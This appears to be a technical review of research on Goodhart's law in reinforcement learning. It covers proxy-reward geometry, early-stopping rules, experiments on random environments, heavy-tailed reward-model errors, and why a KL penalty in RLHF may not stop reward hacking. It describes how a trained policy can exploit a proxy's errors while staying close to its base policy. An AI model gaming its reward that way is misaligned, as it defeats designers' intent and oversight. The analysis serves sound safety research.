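Suppose an agent faces one of three yes-or-no decisions, each equally likely, and the proxy gives 3, 2 and 1 points for a yes. The agent starts by answering at random. Steepest ascent raises the three chances of a yes in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, so the chance for the 3-point decision reaches 1 first. The path then turns to run at 53 degrees to the proxy, where the true return can fall only if the true and proxy rewards are more than 37 degrees apart. When the chance for the 2-point decision also reaches 1, the path turns again, to 74.5 degrees, and the true return can fall if the rewards are more than 15.5 degrees apart. If the true rewards for a yes are 3, 2 and −0.1, they are 17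 degrees from the proxy, so the true return rises until the second turn and then falls.

Training settles the decisions with the largest differences in proxy reward first and those with the smallest last. A small error in the proxy can reverse a small difference, such as 1 point, but not a larger one, such as 3 points.

Karwowski and colleagues conclude that Goodharting becomes more likely as optimisation pressure grows. However, their proposition shows only that more of the possible true rewards can decrease on later segments, and a claim about likelihood also requires a distribution over those rewards. The conclusion holds if the true reward lies at a fixed angle from the proxy in a random direction, because a larger α then always gives a larger chance of a decrease.

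These chances can be small, though. Suppose the true reward is 34 degrees from the proxy and a segment runs at 79 degrees to the proxy, as in the three-action example. In two dimensions, the true return falls along the segment for half of all true rewards at 34 degrees. In 10 dimensions it falls for about 21% of them, and in 100 dimensions for about 0.2%, because a random error in a high-dimensional space has only a small component along any one direction. But a long path has many segments, and the last ones may run at nearly 90 degrees to the proxy, where the chance approaches one half. These percentages also assume random errors, and designers' errors aren't random. The condition on the angles describes the worst case, so a turn that satisfies it may still be harmless for almost every true reward.

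### A rule for when to stop

A designer who doesn't know the true reward may still know that it lies within some angle θ of the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues use this to work out which steps are safe. Their Theorem 1 compares any two policies A and B. Some reward within θ of the proxy ranks A above B exactly when

[J₁(B) − J₁(A)] / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin θ · ‖MR₁‖

where J₁ is the proxy return, MR₁ is the projected proxy reward and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of distance.

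The proof uses the angles from the previous argument. Let α be the angle between the proxy and the step from A to B. No reward within θ of the proxy can be more than θ + α from the step, so if θ + α is at most 90 degrees, none of them falls. If it is larger, tilting the proxy directly away from the step by up to θ produces a reward more than 90 degrees from the step, and that reward does fall. The dividing line is α = 90° − θ, where cos α = sin θ. The proxy gain per unit of distance is cos α times ‖MR₁‖, which gives the inequality. (The paper states the theorem for angles up to 180 degrees, but it holds only up to 90, since the sine shrinks again beyond that while the danger doesn't.)

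The stopping rule, their Corollary 1, applies this test to each step of training and halts before the first one that satisfies the inequality. In the three-action example, with a true reward of 0.6, 1, 0 and a bound of exactly 34 degrees, the projected proxy has length 0.748 and the threshold is 0.56 × 0.748 = 0.42. On the first segment the proxy return rises by 0.311 over a distance of 0.416, or 0.748 per unit. On the next it rises by 0.089 over 0.629, or 0.14 per unit, so training stops at the turn, where the true return is at its peak of 0.778. (The published pseudocode has the inequality in its loop the wrong way round, and would halt this run before it began.)

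Theorem 1 can also compare the final policy directly with the base policy. Moving from the uniform policy to always taking action 1 raises the proxy by 0.4 over a distance of 0.816, or 0.49 per unit. With a bound of 34 degrees, the threshold is 0.42, so no compatible true reward can end below its starting value, even if training runs to completion. With a bound of 54 degrees, the threshold rises to 0.60, and some compatible true rewards can end below their starting values, including the one in the table. A designer who cares only about improving on the base policy can use this weaker test and train for longer.

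The rule can also stop training when continuing would raise the true return. If the true reward is 1, 0.2, 0 and the bound is 38 degrees, training stops at the same turn with a true return of 0.644, although continuing would have reached 1. The designer can't tell this case from the harmful one, because the proxy and the path are identical in both. In this example, the true return falls after the turn for only about a third of the reward directions within 34 degrees of the proxy. In the randomly generated environments, stopping early often lost a substantial amount of true return.

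Karwowski and colleagues also give an upper limit on the shortfall from the best possible true return. For rewards of length 1, the limit is the polytope's diameter minus the product of cos θ and the distance travelled. In the three-action example, the limit is 1.07 and the actual shortfall is 0.31. The proof assumes that each unit of distance adds cos θ to the true return, which is correct only until the path first turns.

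Corollary 1 also claims that the stopping point has the highest worst-case true return of any policy on the path. The paper gives no separate proof of this, and the three-decision example contradicts it. With a bound of 16 degrees, the rule stops just before the last stretch, where a true reward 15.5 degrees from the proxy can lose return. When compatible true rewards are scaled to the proxy's length, their smallest gain over the starting policy is 0.83 at the stopping point and 0.85 at the end of the path. Some of them do lose return on the last stretch, but they had gained more than the minimum before it. The rule does guarantee that return does not fall under any compatible true reward at any step before training stops.

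### Training for the worst case directly

The stopping rule chooses only among policies that ordinary training happens to visit. Proposition 4 of the same paper searches all policies for the one whose worst-case true return is highest. Split the displacement from the starting policy into a part that runs along the projected proxy, with length d∥, and a part at right angles to it, with length d⊥. If every possible true reward is scaled to the proxy's length, the smallest true gain that any of them assigns to the move is

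‖MR₁‖ · (cos θ · d∥ − sin θ · d⊥)

because the worst reward is the one tilted by θ directly away from the displacement. Dividing by cos θ leaves the gain in proxy return minus a penalty of tan θ · ‖MR₁‖ for each unit of sideways movement. The published formula uses the occupancy measure itself, but a return is fixed by the projected reward only up to a constant, so the formula needs a reference policy from which to measure.

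The penalty is zero when the designer is certain of the proxy and grows without limit as θ approaches 90 degrees. Any local maximum of the objective is also a global maximum, because the minimum of several linear functions is concave. In the three-action example with a 34-degree bound, the maximum is at the turning point found by the stopping rule. In the three-decision example with a 16-degree bound, maximising the objective goes past the rule's stopping point and optimises the proxy fully.

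Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, arrive at a formula of the same form from a statistical starting point. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation r over the states and actions that a base policy visits. If both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 there, the true gain over the base policy is at least

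r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

where P is the new policy's average proxy reward and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, a distance based on squared probability ratios. Here r takes the place of cos θ, P is the distance moved along the proxy, and √(χ² − P²) is the distance moved sideways. For a single decision with a uniform base policy, this is the same bound as before.

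The formulas differ when there is more than one state. Liu and colleagues weight distance by how often the base policy takes each action, so a move towards rarely used actions counts as a long one, and there is no guarantee for actions that the base policy never takes. They also measure correlation over single steps, without removing the parts of a reward that can't affect the ranking. For the cleaning robot under the coin-tossing policy, the two rewards have a step-by-step correlation of −0.35, so going by the bound, one would not optimise the proxy at all, although the cosine of the rewards' projected angle is 0.73.

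They tested their objective on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a small gridworld and a language model trained on a learned reward. The objective gave better worst-case returns than the method from *Correlated Proxies*, which subtracts a simpler penalty for moving away from the base policy, and its true returns were competitive. But they computed the worst case from the same set of rewards, with the same r, that their method trains against, so we should expect it to do better on that measure. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose monitoring.

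### What the geometry takes for granted

The polytope exists only if there are finitely many states and actions, and even then it can be too large to work with. An environment with ten states and three actions in each state has 59,049 deterministic policies. Karwowski and colleagues say that the exact projection their algorithm needs is infeasible to compute, and their experiments use two other training methods that approximate steepest ascent. They suggest estimating occupancy measures from sample runs, but expect this to be resource-intensive and noisy.

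Both reward functions and the environment's transition probabilities must also stay fixed during training. If the designer updates the proxy, its direction of steepest increase changes, and the argument that gains slow with each turn no longer applies.

The description of the path depends on training being close to steepest ascent in the space of occupancy measures. Real methods adjust the parameters of a policy, so they may take a different path through that space. The cleaning robot's true return peaked at 5.71 as its choices became less random, but it would peak at 6.07 under exact steepest ascent from the same starting policy. Both paths end at the same policy. A method that gives every action a nonzero probability never quite reaches a face, so its path curves instead of turning sharply, and the true return begins to fall gradually.

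The stopping rule depends less on the path being regular than the description of the path does. Theorem 1 holds for any two policies, so stopping before the first unsafe step prevents a fall in true return whatever path training follows. On an irregular path, the rule may stop too early, at a bad step with better ones after it.

This safeguard depends heavily on the bound, however. If the bound is larger than necessary, training stops too soon. If the true reward lies outside it, Karwowski and colleagues warn that the result can be as bad as optimising the proxy with no safeguard. They suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or by paying experts to judge the true reward directly. They also sketch a scheme in which training pauses whenever the next step might be unsafe, and resumes once the designer has obtained a more accurate proxy with a tighter bound.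 They argue that if the bounds shrink to zero, this scheme reaches the policy that is optimal for the true reward after finitely many improvements to the proxy. The polytope has finitely many faces, so below some small angle, raising the proxy along any of them no longer lowers the true reward.

The angle depends on everything the agent could do in the environment, including things nobody has thought to check. Suppose the three-action agent has a fourth action the designer overlooked, worth 1.2 points under the proxy and −1 under the true reward. The angle is still 34 degrees over the first three actions, but it is about 100 degrees over all four, and the true return falls from the first step of training.

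## How often does this happen in randomly generated environments?

The geometry shows which turns can lower the true return, but not how many of them do. To measure this, Karwowski and colleagues generated environments and pairs of rewards at random, then trained agents on the proxies. The true return ended below its peak in 19.3% of cases. This figure is empirical and applies only to the mixture of environments and rewards they sampled.

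### What went into the sample

They used four kinds of environment. A terminal state is one that ends the episode.

| Environment | How it works | Size | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | The agent moves in four directions or waits, and two opposite corners are terminal | 2 × 2 to 14 × 14 cells | 35% |
| Cliff | A grid with a cliff along the bottom row, where each move beside the edge has a 50% chance of a fall | 2 × 2 to 9 × 9 cells | 17% |
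| Random process | Each action leads to the various states with randomly drawn probabilities, and two states are terminal | 2 to 512 states, 2 to 4 actions | 35% |
| Tree | Each action picks one of two branches, and half of the leaves are terminal while the rest lead back to the root | 2 to 9 levels | 13% |

(The shares follow from run counts in the paper's appendix, which don't quite fit the stated sizes. The cliff grids have as many runs as each of the two kinds of grid world, although the text lists fewer sizes for them.)

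The reward for a step depended only on the state the agent entered. In most environments, entering a terminal state gave a random reward between 0 and 1, and entering any other state gave a random penalty between 0 and 1. Falling off the cliff gave a penalty of up to 5. Half of the grid worlds had a random route between the two corners along which steps had no penalty. The discount factor was 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99, and the experimenters set 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the rewards, chosen at random, to zero.

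For each environment they drew two rewards, R₀ and R₁, independently. R₀ served as the true reward, and the proxies were ten blends of the two:

Rₜ = (1 − t) · R₀ + t · R₁

A small t gives a proxy close to the true reward, and t = 1 gives one drawn independently from the same distribution.

They then trained on each proxy in two ways. One was the rule from the cleaning robot's table, with its parameter α. The other adds a bonus for randomness to the proxy reward at each step, equal to α times the entropy of the action probabilities, and finds the best policy for the total. Both methods ran at 27 levels of optimisation pressure between 0.01 and 0.99, with 20 of the levels at 0.8 or above. (The paper's formula for these levels gives α under its own definitions, not λ.)

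This produced 30,400 data points, which aren't independent because they come from 1,520 pairs of rewards, each with ten related proxies and two training methods that gave similar results. Even if the 20 results from a pair gave no more information than a single one, the sampling error on 19.3% would be only about 2 percentage points either way, which matters much less than the choice of what to sample.

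### One case in five

In their introduction, Karwowski and colleagues use the phrase "with high probability", which in mathematics usually means a probability close to 1. Here about four cases in five showed no fall, so their description of the result itself, "common (albeit not universal)", fits better.

The phrase could be right if it refers to the share of reward pairs with at least one proxy that led to a fall. On average, about two of the ten proxies for each pair did. If the falls were spread evenly, nearly every pair would have at least one, but if they were concentrated in a few pairs, most would have none. The paper doesn't report this share.

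The count also includes any positive drop height, however small, so a loss of a thousandth of the possible range counts as much as a loss of half of it. Drop heights in these cases roughly follow an exponential distribution, so small drops far outnumber large ones. Some of the smallest could be numerical errors, since the solver stopped once its estimates changed by less than 0.001.

Other features of the design could raise or lower the figure. The highest pressure tested was 0.99, so the figure leaves out any fall that begins above that. It includes cases where the true return falls from the start, which aren't Goodharting as defined here. If the ten values of t include 0, one proxy in ten is the true reward itself, and the rate among imperfect proxies is about 21%. A random process with two states, as the paper describes it, has only terminal states, so every policy in it is equally good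 and Goodharting can't occur.

A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no replication of this count and no larger sample. The closest study, by Liu and colleagues, doesn't estimate how often falls occur. The original paper includes a second sample of 40,000 data points, which shows that drop height agrees closely with four other measures of Goodharting, but it doesn't report how often falls occur in that sample.

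### What goes with a larger drop

Karwowski and colleagues give the rate for each type of environment only as a chart in the appendix. For the other properties, they analyse the drop height instead. They drew new random processes with 8 to 64 states and varied one property at a time. The last column below comes from their fitted straight lines, taking angles to be in radians and drop heights to be fractions of the possible range.

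| Property | Correlation with drop height | Fitted average drop height |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between proxy and true reward | 0.29 | 0.011 at 45°, 0.030 at 90° |
| Discount factor | 0.07 | 0.003 at 0, 0.010 at 1 |
| Sparsity setting | −0.09 | 0.009 at 0, 0.002 at 1 |
| Number of actions | −0.06 | 0.008 at 2, 0.007 at 16 |
| Number of states | −0.01 | no clear change |

The angle between the proxy and the true reward has the strongest relationship, as the geometry suggests, but it explains only 8% of the variation because the direction of the error also matters. The true return also peaks later when the angle is smaller, so a designer with a good proxy may see no warning until training is nearly complete.

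The averages are so small partly because they include the many cases without a fall. The paper calls the effect of the number of actions surprisingly significant, but going from 2 actions to 16 changes the fitted drop by less than 0.002. Its p-values also look too low. They are consistent with a sample of about 10,000, which would mean counting all ten proxies in each of 1,000 environments as if they were independent. With 1,000 independent cases, a correlation of −0.06 would be only borderline significant.

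The sparsity result is hard to interpret. The main text defines sparsity as the fraction of rewards set to zero, so sparser rewards would go with slightly smaller drops. But the appendix uses a standard value of 1, which would make every reward zero under that definition, so higher values there may mean fewer zeros.

The paper also reports that Goodharting is less severe in short-sighted agents (those with a low discount factor). The cleaning robot shows one way this can happen. Tipping out the bin gives no reward until the robot sweeps up the mess. When leaving a clean room alone gives a reward of 0.4, tipping yields a higher return only if the discount factor is above two-thirds. A robot with a discount factor of 0.6 never learns to prefer tipping, so its true return doesn't fall.

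The discount factor is part of the environment, so the experiment uses the same one for the true return and the proxy return. A lower discount factor therefore makes both the agent and the standard for judging its behaviour more short-sighted, so the experiment doesn't show that training short-sighted agents protects a designer who cares about the long run.

The number of states had no detectable effect on how often Goodharting occurred. Karwowski and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem will persist in larger, more realistic settings. It is some evidence that Goodharting doesn't disappear as environments grow, but the environments tested were tiny compared with those settings, and their rewards were just as random at every size.

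### Why independent rewards are nearly perpendicular

Blending produced proxies at many different distances from the true reward. It relies on the fact that two long lists of independent random numbers that average zero are usually nearly at right angles. When two such lists of n numbers are multiplied entry by entry, the products are positive about as often as negative, so they mostly cancel, and their sum grows only like √n. The cosine of the angle between the lists is this sum divided by the product of their lengths as vectors, which grows like n, so the cosine is typically about 1/√n. With 100 entries that is 0.1, or about 6 degrees from a right angle. With two entries, any angle is equally likely.

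If R₀ and R₁ are perpendicular and equally long, a blend with t = 0.1 lies 6 degrees from the true reward, one with t = 0.5 lies 45 degrees away, and one with t = 0.9 lies 84 degrees away. Evenly spaced values of t therefore give proxies that range from near-perfect to useless.

However, the rewards in this experiment don't average zero. They are always negative in ordinary states and positive in terminal states, so any two draws have a pattern in common. Before any rewards are set to zero, the angle between two long lists of such rewards is only about 41 degrees (a cosine of about 0.75). Projecting the rewards onto the polytope's directions removes only some of this pattern, because the agent does control how soon it reaches a terminal state. If there is just one ordinary state, where the agent can either stay or end the episode, ending it is better under every draw, and any two rewards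 agree completely. The blends are therefore probably closer to the true reward than the argument from perpendicular vectors implies.

The chance that the true return falls during training is easy to calculate for a single choice among three actions. Suppose the proxy points in a random direction, the true reward lies at an angle θ to either side of it with equal chance, and training follows steepest ascent from the uniform policy. The path first hits an edge of the triangle of policies and then follows that edge. The angle between the proxy and the edge's outward normal is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 60 degrees. The true return falls along the edge if the true reward lies on the other side of the normal from the proxy. This happens with probability θ/120 for θ up to 60 degrees, and one half for θ from 60 to 90 degrees.

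If θ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 90 degrees, a fall occurs in 33% of cases. The rate is 6% if designers keep their proxies within 15 degrees and 50% if their proxies are all more than 60 degrees off. All three calculations use the same environment and training method.

### Do designers make random mistakes?

Any proxy at less than 90 degrees to the true reward can be written as a blend of the true reward and an error perpendicular to it, so using blends doesn't exclude any such proxy. But the experiment assumes that the error otherwise has no particular relation to the true reward or to the environment.

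That assumption can change the rate as much as the angle does. In the three-action case, if designers always identify the best action and misjudge only the other two, training ends at the best action and the true return never falls, however large the angle. If they instead always swap the best two actions and rank the third correctly, the true return always ends below its peak. Random errors produce a mixture of these cases.

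Random blends are a reasonable model when the errors are many, small and unrelated, as when a designer enters hundreds of values by hand and gets each one slightly wrong. They are also a neutral starting point when nothing is known about the error. In the discussion of Karwowski and colleagues' LessWrong summary of the paper, a co-author defends giving every state and action equal weight. Realistic behaviour covers only a few states, so equal weighting tests whether two rewards agree across most of what could happen, including behaviour nobody has seen yet.

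Several commenters found this unconvincing. One called choosing rewards uniformly at random "an extremely dubious assumption". John Wentworth argued that the classic examples of Goodhart's law involve a different kind of error. If a proxy return is within some margin of the true return for every policy, then optimising the proxy loses at most twice that margin. But Soviet factories rewarded for the number of nails they made produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The count was a fair guide to useful output only while the factories made ordinary nails. A random blend spreads its error over all states, so it doesn't follow this pattern of being accurate for ordinary behaviour and failing for unfamiliar behaviour.

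The author's reply accepts much of this. A proxy can look close to the true reward on the behaviour people observe and still be far from it when every state and action counts equally. Many real cases of Goodharting would then belong with the wide-angle cases in the sample, where drops tend to be larger, so the overall figure of 19.3% would probably understate their risk.

Designers also revise their proxies after watching agents misbehave, and random blends don't account for this. Revision should remove many harmful errors, which would make the sampled rate higher than the rate in practice. But the errors that survive are the ones nobody noticed in testing, and those may be more likely to appear only under strong optimisation.

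Studies of proxies designed by people don't establish how often this happens in real projects. According to Karwowski and colleagues, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2021) built proxies by hand for several environments and found that most of them led to reward hacking, much more than one in five. But Pan and colleagues were studying misspecified rewards, so they had reason to build proxies that might fail. *Correlated Proxies* also finds reward hacking in realistic domains, including language models, but a few chosen cases can't show how common it is. Estimating the rate in real projects would require a sample of the proxies that designers actually use, with the true return measured throughout training.

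### The price of never falling

Karwowski and colleagues used the same environments to test their stopping rule, which halts training before return could fall under any true reward within a given angle of the proxy. The rule eliminated the falls in true return, as the theorem guarantees. The table shows how much true return agents trained with the first of the two methods gave up by stopping early instead of fully optimising the proxy. The averages for the other method are within about 2 points of these.

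| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | Loss exceeded in a quarter of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random process | 10% | 0.1% | 14% |
| Tree | 21% | 9% | 39% |
| Grid world, ordinary rewards | 31% | 22% | 54% |
| Grid world with a free route | 41% | 37% | 68% |
| Cliff | 44% | 42% | 71% |

Stopping early loses about 26% on average over all runs. The figures leave out 320 data points for which the algorithm failed numerically. Some agents gained by stopping, in one case by 62%, but others lost everything full training would have achieved. Even in the runs where a drop would have occurred, stopping often lost more than it saved. On the paper's fitted line for those runs, stopping breaks even at a drop height of about 0.21, and most drops are far smaller.

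The rule gives up so much because it is based on the worst possible error, however unlikely. With a bound of 84 degrees, training stops once the path turns 6 degrees away from the proxy, so it will often end at the first face the path meets. The rule also stops training if the bound is 60 degrees and the path has turned 60 degrees. But if the space of policies has 100 dimensions, then among true rewards that lie 60 degrees from the proxy in a random direction, fewer than one in 2,000 would decrease at all on the next stretch.

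One LessWrong commenter expected the rule to stop training "so early as to be useless" and gave the example of an agent playing Mario whose proxy rewards moving right. At first, moving right also makes Mario more likely to fall into a pit, so a reward for falling into pits would rise with the proxy, then drop as soon as the agent learned to jump. To prevent that drop, the rule would have to stop training before Mario cleared the first obstacle. Another commenter replied that a bound on the angle can exclude such perverse rewards, but said that how to obtain the bound is "a pretty big question".

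The early-stopping rule was given the actual angle between the two rewards, which a real designer would have to guess. But the test also put the rule at a disadvantage, because the rule is designed to protect against the worst error and the errors were drawn at random. If designers' mistakes tend to lie in the directions that optimisation exploits, stopping early would prevent more harm than it did in the experiments.

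## Does it matter how the proxy's errors are distributed?

Unlike a random blend of two rewards, many real proxies are almost right nearly everywhere and badly wrong in a few cases, as when a bug gives full marks to an empty answer. To study how much this matters, several papers set the MDP aside and model a single choice among many possible outputs, such as replies to a question. Each output has a true value V and a proxy score

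U = V + X

where X is the error. A base policy produces outputs at random, so V and X are random variables, and optimisation makes high-scoring outputs more common.

Much depends on the expected true value at each score, E[V | U = u]. If that value never falls as u rises, stronger selection on the score can't lower the expected true value overall, because selection only moves probability towards higher scores.

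### Normal errors

Suppose V and X are jointly normal with mean zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. For jointly normal variables, the best prediction of one from another is a straight line, whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. The covariance of V and U is a + c, and the variance of U is a + b + 2c, so

E[V | U = u] = (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · u

The slope is positive whenever true value and proxy score are positively correlated, however weakly. An output that is z standard deviations above average on the proxy is on average ρz standard deviations above average in true value, where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy and 0.32 above it in true value. Choosing from a million outputs would increase this small gain, so imperfect correlation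 doesn't imply harm.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the same slope for outputs above a high threshold. They require the true value to have a larger variance than the error. This guarantees that a + c is positive, but it is a stronger condition than the result needs, because a + c can be positive without it. If a + c is negative, as when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the true value falls from the start.

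They also show that the correlation between proxy and true value within the selected group shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. If V and X are independent with equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 over all outputs but only about 0.2 among the top one in a million. Selecting by the proxy still works well, since the average true value of those top outputs is about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, but a designer who looked only at them might think the proxy was nearly useless.

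### Heavier tails

When the errors follow other distributions, a very high score can be much weaker evidence of true value. Suppose the error is independent of the true value, and compare outputs worth 1 with outputs worth 0. An output worth 1 scores u if its error is u − 1, while an output worth 0 needs an error of u. The table shows how many times more likely the smaller error is. A score of u multiplies the odds that the output is worth 1 rather than 0 by this factor.

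| Distribution of the error | Score of 5 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 90 | 13,000 | over 10⁴³ |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, density proportional to x⁻⁴ | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.04 |

If the proxy's errors are normally distributed, a higher score is stronger evidence that an output is good. With exponential errors, the strength of that evidence stays constant as scores rise. With power-law errors, the evidence disappears at high scores, because an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99.

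*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* calculates this effect for a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, selection raises the expected true value to a plateau, which is 0.90 if the errors average 0.1 and 0.58 if they average 1. With power-law errors, the expected true value rises and then falls back to 0.5, its average without selection.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general version of the power-law result. They take an independent error that is subexponential, meaning that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always supplies nearly all of it. Power-law and log-normal errors both qualify. If the tail of the true value is lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t, then E[V | U ≥ t] returns to the plain average of V as the threshold t grows. The proof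 divides the ways of passing the threshold by the size of V:

1. V is moderate and the error supplies almost all of the score. The error's tail is so flat here that passing the threshold reveals almost nothing about V.
2. V and the error are both large. This is rare, because one enormous error is likelier than two large contributions.
3. V supplies almost all of the score. This is rarer than the first case because V has the lighter tail.
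4. V is very negative and an even larger error makes up for it. This is rare on both counts.

The first case becomes dominant as the threshold rises. By contrast, they prove that if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and falls without large jumps, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value also grows without limit.

In the first result, called "catastrophic Goodhart", optimisation loses everything it had gained, but no more. An independent error can't make selection worse than no selection. For any given error, an output with a higher true value has a higher score, and so is at least as likely to be selected. The selected outputs are therefore at least as good on average as the base policy's, so the true return doesn't end below its starting value, although the drop height can be large.

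Both theorems describe a limit, which may be far beyond any realistic amount of selection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* computes a case in which the true value and the error both follow power laws, and the error has the thicker tail but only 1/256 of the true value's spread. Harm appears only among about the top one in four million. The same paper reports a numerical result for log-normal errors in which the true value rises, falls and then rises to a new high, with a warning that the computation may be unreliable. Log-normal errors are subexponential, so by the theorem of Kwa and colleagues the true value must eventually fall back to 0.5. But in the case computed, where the logarithm of the error has a standard deviation of about 0.24, even a fall to 0.55 would require selecting fewer than one output in 10⁹⁰.

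If the error is independent of the true value and the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for normal and exponential errors, then E[V | U = u] never falls as u rises, however strong the selection and whatever the distribution of the true value. This is because a higher score never makes the larger of two possible true values, which implies the smaller error, less likely relative to the other. A heavy-tailed error can't meet this condition, and a light-tailed one can also fail to if its density has more than one peak.

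### Errors that depend on the true value

Independence between the error and the true value is a strong assumption. Outputs that fool a grader often differ in quality from those that don't, and the theorems' conclusions can then fail even when the errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value is standard normal. The proxy is exact for outputs with true values beyond 1 in either direction, and has a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4 for the rest. If every output had this error, independently of its true value, the expected true value would be a fifth of the score and would rise with it without limit. But because the proxy is exact for the best and worst outputs, very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors, and the expected true value approaches 1. (Their footnote gives the limit as 0, but among the mediocre outputs,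 high scores still favour those with true values closest to 1.) Making a proxy more accurate for excellent outputs can therefore make it worse for strong selection if it remains inaccurate for mediocre ones.

Majka and El-Mhamdi claim in their abstract that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. They prove this for jointly normal variables, but the example shows that it doesn't hold for all light-tailed ones.

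When the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, dependence between the error and the true value can do much more damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* constructs a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but a thicker tail for worse outputs. A designer who checked only the error's mean and variance at each true value would miss the problem, yet the expected true value goes to minus infinity as selection strengthens.

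Majka and El-Mhamdi construct another case, where the true value is exponential with mean 1 and large errors occur almost only when the true value is near zero. The error follows a power law with density proportional to x⁻ᵇ for x above 1. Among outputs that score above a high threshold m, the expected true value is about m^−(b−1). At a threshold of 100, it is about 0.0001 for b = 3 and 0.000001 for b = 4. The lighter tail (b = 4) does more harm here because an error of a given size occurs with a true value even closer to zero. When the error is independent of the true value, a heavier tail does more harm, so the effect of the tail's thickness depends on how the error is related to the true value.

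They sort the possible limits into four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens as selection strengthens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | True value goes to its maximum and stays correlated with the proxy among selected outputs | Independent power laws, with the thicker tail on the true value |
| Benign | True value goes to its maximum, but the correlation goes to zero | Jointly normal, positively correlated |
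| Weak | True value stays below some level short of its maximum | True value between 0 and 1, independent exponential or power-law error |
| Strong | True value goes to its minimum | Large errors concentrated on the worst outputs |

These labels don't show whether Goodharting occurs, because the weak outcome includes both the exponential case, where the true value levels off, and the power-law case, where it rises and then falls. The earlier paper by El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "strong" differently, for any case in which proxy and true value become negatively correlated among the top outputs, including the power-law case.

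That paper includes a simulation in which dependence arises without anyone building it in. A recommender system adjusts its suggestions to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen, and the proxy underestimates the drift. Over 100,000 versions of the recommender, the proxy's correlation with true satisfaction was 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, while the best version had a true score of 56,539. The paper doesn't present this toy model as evidence about real recommenders, but the model shows that a correlation of 0.8 doesn't guarantee that choosing the highest proxy score will give a result close to the best.

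### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the proxy is a reward model fitted to people's judgements. To keep the trained policy π near the base policy π₀, they usually maximise

E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

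If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, keeping a policy close to the base policy does not ensure that it stays where the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any target expected proxy reward and any KL divergence above zero, some policy reaches the target within that divergence from the base policy.

This policy leaves the base policy almost unchanged but raises the probability of rewards above some very large level t to about c/t. The average reward then rises by at least about c, because these rewards contribute at least t times c/t. The KL divergence from the base policy is roughly (c/t) log(1/p), where p is the base policy's probability of a reward above t. For a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t increases.

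Suppose errors above t have probability t⁻³ under the base policy, and another policy raises the average error by 10. If it does this by producing errors above 1,000 more often, it needs a KL divergence of about 0.1 nats from the base policy. If it uses errors above 1,000,000 instead, it needs only 0.0002 nats, and the share of outputs with such errors rises from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 150,000. The same increase in average error would take at least 50 nats if the error were normal with variance 1, and at least 7.6 nats if it were exponential with mean 1.

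If the true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0002 nats can't change its average by more than about 0.02. The policy therefore has a much higher proxy reward than the base policy but almost the same true value. This part of the argument requires the true value to have light tails, but it doesn't require independence. If the true value has a heavy tail of very bad outcomes, the same theorem applied to losses shows that a policy with a tiny KL divergence can have an arbitrarily large average loss.

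KL divergence stays small for these policies because it uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. Making an output a trillion times likelier contributes only about 28 nats multiplied by its new probability, which is small. A chi-squared penalty, which uses squared probability ratios, would be about 44 million for the policy in the example.

The theorem also applies to language models that choose one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The reward depends only on the finished text, so one can choose the probabilities of whole texts and then work out the token probabilities that produce them.

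These results show that such policies exist, but training may not find them. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the penalised objective always has a policy that scores higher, so Kwa and colleagues say the result depends on how training proceeds. They think reward and KL divergence are more likely to both keep growing, which might still raise the true value.

A stronger result holds if designers stop valuing average proxy reward beyond some ceiling. Policies with almost no KL divergence can then get arbitrarily close to the ceiling, so every near-optimal policy must have almost no divergence and therefore almost no true gain. An informal argument also suggests problems when designers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. In a toy model, a policy can vary the quality of its ordinary outputs, how often it exploits the proxy and how large an error it exploits. Once the average reward is large, the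 policy can exploit larger errors without increasing the divergence by giving up either frequency or quality, and giving up quality reduces the reward far less.

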